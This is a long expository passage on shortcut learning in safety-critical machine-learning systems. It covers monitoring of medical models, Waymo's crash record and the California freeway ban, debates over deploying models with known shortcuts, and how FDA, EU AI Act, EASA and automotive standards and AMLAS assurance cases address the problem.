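Once a system is in use, staff can monitor it in several ways, which differ mainly in how soon they reveal a failure. The fastest is to watch the model's inputs and outputs, because this doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. If the invented hospital scraps scanner B, the scanner rule will label every patient healthy. When it labelled half of all patients ill, the chance of ten healthy labels in a row was only about one in a thousand, so staff could notice the change on the first day.

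They would notice nothing if the hospital instead swapped the two scanners between the clinic and the wards. The rule would still call half of the patients ill, but it would now be wrong about 98% of them. A radiologist who independently read 20 randomly chosen scans would find the rule wrong on nearly all of them.

Random checks are much less likely to catch a shortcut that harms only a few patients. The mixed model from the earlier example misses 40% of the ill patients from scanner A, or about 4 in every 1,000 patients, and gives about 500 in every 1,000 an all-clear. If a radiologist checked 100 of the all-clears, the sample would have a 45% chance of including none of the ill patients missed on scanner A.

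Tracking patients' outcomes can eventually reveal these errors, but using the model can distort the results. If a sepsis warning leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient recovers, the records may make a correct warning look like a false alarm. *From bedside to bench* notes that validation after deployment has its own difficulties. One partial solution is to independently assess a small random sample of patients, regardless of the model's output.

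Developers can also have the system hand uncertain cases to a person. Zhu and colleagues give the example of Klarna, a payments company whose system does this when its confidence falls below a set limit. Such a limit is weak protection against shortcuts, because a model that relies on a shortcut can be wrong while reporting high confidence, as in the earlier calculation with the scanner and the lung shadow.

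The next table applies each kind of evidence to three problems from earlier examples. The entries are judgements based on how each method works.

| Evidence | Scanner linked to the diagnosis at one hospital | Chest drains, which follow the diagnosis everywhere | Surgical ink, missing when the model is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Likely to find it if the other hospitals use scanners differently | Misses it unless somebody counts untreated patients separately | Misses it if the outside images also contain ink |
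| Recurring local validation | Finds it only after the link changes, unless somebody splits the results by scanner | Misses it unless somebody counts untreated patients separately | Misses it if the hospital tests on stored images |
| Silent running | Finds it only if the link has changed | May find it from the timing of the answers | Likely to find it |
| Randomised trial | Finds it only if it harms enough patients in the trial | May find it if the trial counts missed or delayed diagnoses | Likely to find it |
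| Monitoring | Can find it after the link changes | Finds it only if somebody follows untreated patients | Likely to find it, but after patients have been exposed |

### Waymo's crash record and the freeway suspension

Waymo operates robotaxis in several American cities. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, while average human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. There were 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

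Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction in crashes when they examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo's own figures for Austin show a reduction of 84%, but they run to June 2026 and count only crashes with injuries, so both results can be right.

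These differences are too large for chance to explain. A shortcut that often caused injuries on the streets where Waymo operates would have shown up in the record, but a rarer failure might not, because the average combines very different situations. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The record also combines every version of the software and covers too few miles to compare deaths separately. The cities had hardly any snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the use of pre-mapped roads as another limit.

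Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, because its cars had driven too few miles there. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, describes 13 cases in which Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April, after the cars drove past signs announcing closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June.

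The update didn't prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed part of Route 101 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued on other streets. It said that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. Two recalls in November covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

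Public reports don't establish that a shortcut caused these incidents. The cars might have learned to recognise roadworks by features that are common on city streets but missing on freeways. Or they might have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which would fit Waymo's description of the fault in the June recall. The company left the field for the cause blank. Whatever the cause, a record of 271 million miles on ordinary streets did not show how the cars would handle closed freeway lanes.

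### Removal as a condition of use

Some people would forbid using a system in safety-critical work until its developers have removed any known shortcut. They argue that good results under past conditions are weak evidence of how the system will perform under new ones. A known shortcut makes this worry specific, because the developers know that the model's accuracy depends on an arrangement, such as which ward uses which scanner, that a hospital can change without considering the effect on the model.

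They also argue that copies of one model can fail together. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different system, and each system has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, one hospital has a failure each year, and the others can take over its patients. Now suppose all 100 use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a change in image software that makes it fail everywhere. The average is still one failure a year, but when the change happens, no hospital has a working system. The seven Waymo cars that entered the same roadworks on one day are a small example of errors that aren't independent.

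Shared software also makes faults faster to fix. Waymo updated all of its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June, whereas nobody could retrain thousands of human drivers in two weeks. But an inadequate update leaves every car with the same fault.

Even if shortcuts must be removed, developers still need evidence that they are gone, and a correction that works at one hospital may fail at another. Vallée wants medical models to rely on stable biological mechanisms, but treats this as neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere. A model that relies on a local pattern can still work if conditions change little, and one that uses the right mechanism can fail because of measurement errors. Vallée also accepts that a separate model for each place may be better where treatment or infrastructure differs fundamentally.

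Others would allow a system with a known shortcut in conditions where the shortcut does no harm, provided somebody monitors those conditions and can stop the system. People or machines must be able to recognise the limits in time. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways because its maps show where the freeways are. Keeping them out of freeway construction zones is much harder if the fault is that the cars don't recognise those zones. Waymo can warn its cars about planned closures, but not about those that a road crew sets up after an accident.

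A third group thinks good outcomes are enough to justify use. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments whose mechanism nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. On this view, patients benefit more from careful tests of a system's accuracy than from an explanation of how it reaches its answers. London would still limit each system to the tasks for which it has passed such tests.

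The comparison with drugs works best for a model whose reasoning is unknown. Developers who have found a shortcut know part of the mechanism, which gives them a specific reason to expect failure. A doctor who learned that a drug worked only in hospitals with a certain brand of scanner would want to know why before prescribing it elsewhere. A model that relies on a scanner shortcut may also fail when a hospital buys new equipment, which wouldn't change aspirin's chemistry.

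London's position is stricter than it first appears if "good outcomes" means better health and not just agreement with stored diagnoses. For example, even if a model that detects chest drains agreed well with the records, it would probably show little benefit in a trial that measured how soon doctors treated collapsed lungs.

People who judge by outcomes also point out that waiting leads to deaths. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which releasing driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo's own figures imply about 3.1 fewer injury crashes for every million miles its cars drive in place of average human drivers. That estimate covers ordinary streets, so it doesn't measure any harm from the freeway suspension.

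The harm from waiting depends on what people would use in the meantime. In Sweden, two radiologists would still read each mammogram. Judging by MASAI's figures, going without AI would mean about 140 fewer cancers found at screening for every 100,000 women screened. There might also be 21 more interval cancers, though the trial's results are also consistent with no difference or with fewer. Where no radiologist is available, a flawed model might be the only reader, and waiting could do much more harm.

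### Where the positions differ

Much of this dispute is about facts. People who require removal expect conditions to change in ways that nobody foresees, while people who trust monitoring expect to notice in time. Hospitals can test both expectations. They can record how often their scanners, patients and procedures change, and how much a model's accuracy varies between successive local tests. They can also measure how long staff take to discover a failure, for instance by adding scans with known answers to the daily work in a test system.

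An invented example shows why the speed of discovery matters so much. Suppose a system would prevent 100 injuries in the year that developers need to remove a shortcut. There is a 5% chance that the shortcut fails during that year, and if it does, it will cause 50 injuries a day until somebody stops the system. The expected harm equals the benefit when:

0.05 × 50 × number of days = 100

Immediate use prevents more injuries than it causes only if staff would discover the failure within 40 days. Discovery within a week would meet that limit, but waiting is better if discovery would take half a year. If the chance of failure is 25%, the limit is only eight days.

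Systems differ greatly in how quickly their failures become visible. California restricted Waymo's cars six days after the Route 101 incident, which people could see and film. A failure in breast screening could take two years to appear as interval cancers. A shortcut could therefore be acceptable in the first kind of system but not the second, even if its chance of failing were the same in both. Evidence about the chance of failure is harder to get, because a clean record at ten hospitals is consistent with a wide range of failure rates.

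Better measurements wouldn't settle every disagreement about whether to use a model. Suppose a trial showed beyond doubt that a model saves 20 inpatients a year but leads doctors to miss five ill outpatients they would otherwise have treated. Someone who wants to save the most lives would use it if the hospital couldn't limit it to inpatients. Someone who thinks a hospital must not make one group of patients worse off to help another would refuse, even though both accept the same figures.

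## What regulators and safety standards ask for

Laws and safety standards set conditions that hospitals and carmakers must meet when deciding whether to use a system with a known shortcut. A rule could require developers to search for shortcuts, to prove that they have removed them, or only to show that the system performs well enough. Most of the rules below require adequate performance and some kind of search, usually of the data, but none sets a test for proving that a shortcut is gone.

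### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA's draft guidance for companies that want to sell medical devices containing AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), describes shortcut learning without using the term. It warns that a model may learn features specific to one scanner or clinic, or may associate a ruler with disease because every picture of a diseased patient in the dataset includes one. Such a model can make "seemingly accurate (but misleading) predictions based on irrelevant characteristics". The FDA adds that these correlations are particularly hard to spot when the test data contain the same confounder as the training data.

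Its main remedy is to test the model on different data and break down the results by subgroup. In general, "test data should come from sites different from those used to develop" the model, and at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Companies should report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, clinical site, equipment and other relevant confounding factors. They should also test how the model performs under reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs, which would include a new scanner. If they started from a pretrained model, they should name its training data.

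Three sites is a small sample. By the earlier formula, even if the hospitals were chosen at random and the model failed at none of them, it could still fail at up to 63% of all hospitals.

Splitting results by equipment exposes the fault only if the company also separates ill patients from healthy ones. In the hypothetical hospital, the scanner rule is 98% accurate on each machine, but the fault appears in its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies on each one. The FDA lists sensitivity among the suitable measures for devices that give yes-or-no answers, so a company that followed all of the advice would find the fault.

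Subgroup testing might miss a mild shortcut, because the FDA doesn't expect each group to be large enough for a firm statistical conclusion unless the company makes a specific claim about that group. For example, if a model correctly identified six of ten ill patients from scanner A, its true sensitivity there could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

The draft also covers software that rejects poor images before the model analyses them. A device can look more accurate because it rejects the difficult cases, which may come mostly from one scanner. The FDA therefore suggests recalculating the results as if the model had failed on every rejected image. If a device rejects 10% of X-rays and classifies 95% of the rest correctly, the worst-case accuracy is 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%.

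The agency concedes that bias may be "difficult to eliminate completely" and doesn't ask for proof that it has been removed. For devices that help doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a comparison of doctors working with and without the device. Such a comparison, like the one for OsteoDetect, doesn't show which features the software uses.

None of this advice is binding. The FDA explains that "should" means recommended but not required. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the document as a second-tier priority, but on 1 October 2026 the agency made a final version one of its top priorities for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

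Companies do have to comply with the law on medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026. Most reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A new device could therefore qualify even if nobody had checked the older one for shortcuts. The FDA generally doesn't require a plan for monitoring performance under this procedure. Companies must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a diagnosis missed because of a shortcut is hard to recognise as a malfunction.

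Since 2022, the law has made it easier to correct a model by letting companies agree on certain changes with the FDA in advance. A company that expects to retrain its model for new scanners, for example, may not need a new application each time. But the Congressional Research Service notes that several types of AI radiology device had been under consideration for exemption from 510(k) review. The FDA would not review an exempt device's results by scanner or site before the device went on sale.

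### Generative AI in medicine

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that generate text or other content, such as medical chatbots. According to its web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The Congressional Research Service found no such devices authorised by June 2026, but *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, cites one narrow product cleared in December 2025. The product's language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the medical response, which leaves less room for a learned shortcut.

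Regulators usually test software on a representative sample of inputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as saying that the range of inputs and outputs for generative devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The agency is considering an approach inspired by how examiners assess doctors. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers would test a device's safety, clinical proficiency and generalisability, or whether its abilities hold up under the conditions in which it is likely to be used.

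Innolitics lists the proposed tests of generalisability, in which testers would rephrase questions, change the order of the information, and compare results across demographic groups, dialects and levels of literacy. Rephrasing could expose a model that relies on wording. The list doesn't mention scanners or hospitals, though the 2025 draft does. Withholding an image to see whether the model invents one would fit the paper's proposed tests of false confidence, but testers would have to think of doing it.

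The FDA would evaluate the finished product, not the general model inside it. That makes sense because the device maker's instructions and safeguards can change how the model behaves. However, the device maker may know little about the pretraining data or the shortcuts the model could have learned from it. The FDA suggests that developers of general models could voluntarily file confidential information about their training data, which device makers could cite.

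The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this, arguing that a study before release covers one version of the software in one population, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. This is reasonable for unsuspected shortcuts, but the proposed kinds of monitoring have gaps. Rerunning a benchmark test keeps any confounder the benchmark contains. As described earlier, sample reviews can miss errors in a small group, and drift checks react only after something has changed.

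The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November 2026, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The law firm expects no separate standard of evidence for generative devices.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to search for shortcuts. Its strict rules for high-risk systems cover many medical devices that contain AI. *Article 10* requires companies to examine these systems' data for biases "likely to affect the health and safety of persons" and take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those they identify. A link between scanner and diagnosis that leads a model to miss ill outpatients would plausibly count as such a bias.

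This duty has two weaknesses as a safeguard against shortcuts. The company must mitigate only the biases it has identified, so the duty does not cover a confounder that nobody suspects. The duty also concerns data, but a model can learn a shortcut from pretraining data that the company has never seen.

Article 10 also requires data to be "sufficiently representative", but this doesn't necessarily prevent shortcut learning. The invented hospital's 1,000 X-rays represent its patients perfectly, which is why a model trained on them learns to rely on the scanner. A dataset with equal numbers in all four groups would be less representative of the hospital but safer to train on. The Act partly allows for this by requiring companies to consider the particular setting in which people will use a system, so a company planning to sell to other hospitals would have to consider how those hospitals use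 their scanners.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and companies must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act gives no figure for what is appropriate, and technical standards are meant to supply the detail. If a system keeps learning while in use, companies must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. A hospital would create this kind of feedback loop if it retrained a model on diagnoses that doctors had copied from that model.

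These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator, the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review gives employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure as examples. The original date was 2 August 2026.
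- 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Until August 2028, companies that sell an X-ray model in the EU must comply with the existing law on medical devices. This law requires clinical evidence of safety and performance but does not specifically require companies to look for shortcuts.

The amendment also moved industrial machinery out of the full high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write the same kinds of requirement into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A safety system that relied on the speed of a metal press would come under those rules. The press network described earlier only checked the quality of parts, so it probably wouldn't. Cars and aircraft were already outside the full regime because the EU regulates them through their own laws.

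### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for consultation in November 2025. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and is meant to bring aviation into line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The proposal builds on a 2024 EASA concept paper that set out what the agency calls learning assurance. An applicant first defines the operating conditions in detail, down to the inputs the model will receive. For a camera that recognises runways, these could include the weather, time of day, angle of approach and type of runway. The applicant must then show that the data cover these conditions completely and representatively, keep the training and test data separate, and estimate how well the model will generalise to new cases.

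One standard way to express this estimate is a generalisation bound. With 95% confidence, and if the developers chose the test cases at random and did not use them to build the model:

error in use ≤ error on the test + √(ln 20 / 2n)

Here n is the number of independent test cases. With 10,000 test images, the error in use should be at most 1.2 percentage points above the test error. But the formula assumes that the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images. If the test images come from five airports and the model recognises the buildings around them, the bound will hold at those five airports and may be badly wrong at a sixth.

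Protection against shortcuts therefore comes mainly from the description of the operating conditions. If the description includes the runway's surroundings, the applicant has to collect images from varied surroundings, and testing should reveal the shortcut. If nobody thinks to include the surroundings, the applicant can meet the data requirements with a model that still relies on the shortcut.

EASA took comments until February 2026 and planned a second proposal to apply the framework to particular fields of aviation. In July 2026, the regulation that postponed the AI Act's duties also amended the EU's main aviation law. The technical provisions in NPA 2025-07 are not binding, even after adoption. EASA calls such provisions acceptable means of compliance, and a company may propose another way to meet the law if it can show that its method is adequate. The company must still comply with the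 underlying aviation law, and an aircraft cannot enter service without approval.

### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is an international specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It adds to older standards on electronic faults and on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. A shortcut is a hazard of the second kind, since nothing in the car is broken. Under the specification, developers derive safety requirements for the AI, analyse how shortcomings in the data or model could violate them, and argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Their analysis should consider whether the data are complete, representative and independent enough for the purpose.

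UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, including driverless cars, also requires developers to argue in a safety case that their product is safe. Independent assessors check the case. The standard lists many topics and known pitfalls that the case must address, but sets no pass mark for driving. Developers can decide how many miles are enough and how many crashes are too many, provided they can defend the choice.

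UL 4600 also asks developers to link measurements to the claims in the safety case. For example, a company that claims its cars recognise closed lanes can count how often a car enters one. Even a single entry would be evidence against the claim, so the company could learn that its argument was faulty without waiting for a crash. The Waymo cars that drove into roadworks without a collision would have counted against such a claim.

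Both standards are voluntary. American carmakers have traditionally certified their own vehicles instead of asking the federal government for approval, and the road safety regulator can demand a recall afterwards. A state can add its own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

### What binds, and what governs research

The table shows what each set of rules would require of someone whose model might have a shortcut, and its status in December 2026.

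| Rules | Search for shortcuts | Evidence of removal | Evidence of performance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft of 2025 | Results by site, equipment and patient group | None | Tests on data from other sites | Advice, still a draft |
| FDA discussion paper | Possibly rephrased questions and group results | None | Under discussion | Questions only |
| EU AI Act | Examination of the data for harmful bias | Must mitigate biases found, but no set proof | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
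| EASA proposal | Checks that data cover the operating conditions | None | Estimate of generalisation | Advisory |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Analysis of shortcomings in data and model | Only if the argument depends on it | Set by the developer's safety requirements | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Known pitfalls | Only if the safety case depends on it | No pass mark | Voluntary |

A voluntary standard can still matter, because a hospital or city can write it into a contract and a court may ask why a company ignored it.

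Most of these rules don't apply to research models. The AI Act, as given in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A research model that predicts how a drug binds, or one that appears to predict beer drinking from knee X-rays, therefore carries no legal duty beyond the ordinary rules of research. Journals and funders can ask for more. Under the REFORMS checklist, for example, researchers check for data leakage and state where their findings should hold, but journals and authors choose whether to adopt it.

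In the United States, rules on experimental devices and on the protection of human subjects may apply once a research model affects patients. People disagree about how to regulate models that hospitals build for their own use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate framework for models developed and used in academic medical centres. He opposes both treating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

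### Assurance cases and AMLAS

When rules set no pass mark, developers need to show that their evidence is sufficient. An assurance case does this by breaking a broad claim, such as "this system is safe enough for this use", into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Readers can then see which evidence supports each claim and where support is missing. The method is used in driving, and the FDA has recommended it for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body.

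In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building assurance cases for machine learning. It has six stages:

1. Describe the system, its surroundings and the harm that a wrong answer could cause.
2. Turn this into safety requirements for the model, covering both performance and robustness.
3. Specify what data the requirements call for, and show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
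4. Train the model, record the reasons for each important choice, and test it internally.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers haven't seen.
6. Show that the requirements still hold once the model is part of the working system.

For each stage, AMLAS provides a template for the argument and a list of the documents needed to complete it. If verification fails, the developers return to an earlier stage. Developers can consider shortcuts at several points, particularly when they choose the data and verify the model, but AMLAS doesn't prescribe a specific test for shortcuts.

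A well-organised safety case can still be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that people had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. Developers may make the same mistake if they assume a model is safe because it has a high test score. Reviewers can guard against this by looking for ways each claim could be false.

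### A case for the scanner model

Suppose the invented hospital has retrained its pneumonia model to stop it relying on the scanner. The hospital wants to use the model to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, though every image will still be read by a radiologist within 24 hours. Its main claim is that the model is safe enough to order the queue for adults scanned on the hospital's two current machines.

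| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A wrong answer can delay a reading to the 24-hour limit but can't cancel it | The written procedure and records of reading times |
| Safety requirements | The queue is safe enough if the model finds at least 90% of ill patients on each scanner and wrongly flags at most 20% of healthy ones | Doctors' analysis of how delays affect patients |
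| Data | The training data let a model separate the disease from the scanner | Equal weight for all four groups, and diagnoses confirmed by a second radiologist |
| Learning | The developers took suitable steps against the shortcut | Training records and a comparison with the uncorrected model |
| Verification | The model meets the requirements and doesn't depend on the scanner | At most two misses among 61 ill patients from each scanner, and false alarms within the limit. Adding the other scanner's noise rarely changes an answer, and with a rectangle over the lungs the model can only guess |
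| Deployment | The requirements continue to hold | A period of silent running, then regular comparison with radiologists' readings |

In a sample of 61 ill patients, the model can miss at most two if the result is to give 95% confidence that its miss rate is no higher than 10%. Finding that many ill patients from scanner A would take about 6,100 consecutive patients, which is feasible for a large hospital.

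The test on scanner A can expose any confounder that separates the wards from the clinic, not only the scanner, if the effect is large enough. Suppose only ward patients wear heart-monitor wires, and the model uses the wires as a sign of illness. It would then miss ill outpatients, who have no wires. The test would reveal this even if nobody had thought about wires, because it checks ill outpatients directly.

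A reviewer could still object that another confounder might be common among ill patients on both scanners. Suppose 98% of the ill patients in the hospital's data couldn't take a deep breath, so their lungs looked small, and the model learned to flag small lungs. It would miss about one of the 61 ill patients on each scanner and would probably pass. Changing the noise wouldn't alter its answers, and covering the lungs with a rectangle would hide their size, so all the evidence in the table could look good. If the hospital later began to X-ray people earlier in the disease, while they could still breathe deeply, the model would put many of them at the back of the queue.

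Once somebody has raised this problem, the developers can test for it by comparing ill patients with small and normal-looking lungs. They can't test for confounders that nobody has thought of, but they can limit the harm. Because a radiologist reads every image within 24 hours, an ill patient whom the model misses waits at most that long, even if nobody identifies the confounder that caused the error.

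Two further limits make the protection more reliable. The radiologists record their own reading before they see the model's answer, so a reassuring answer can't make them less careful. Comparing the two also produces a continuous record of disagreements, in which a run of missed early cases would stand out. The hospital must also repeat the verification before it changes a scanner, the image software or the kind of patients it examines. That rule would have applied to the earlier X-rays only if whoever introduced them knew they counted as a change.

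These limits only partly answer the objection. Some patients with severe pneumonia can't safely wait a day, so a mistake in the queue could still kill someone. The limits also reduce the benefit to the hospital, because the radiologists have as many X-rays to read as before. If the hospital wanted the model to clear patients without a radiologist, the assurance case would have to start again from the first stage, because a missed patient might go home untreated.
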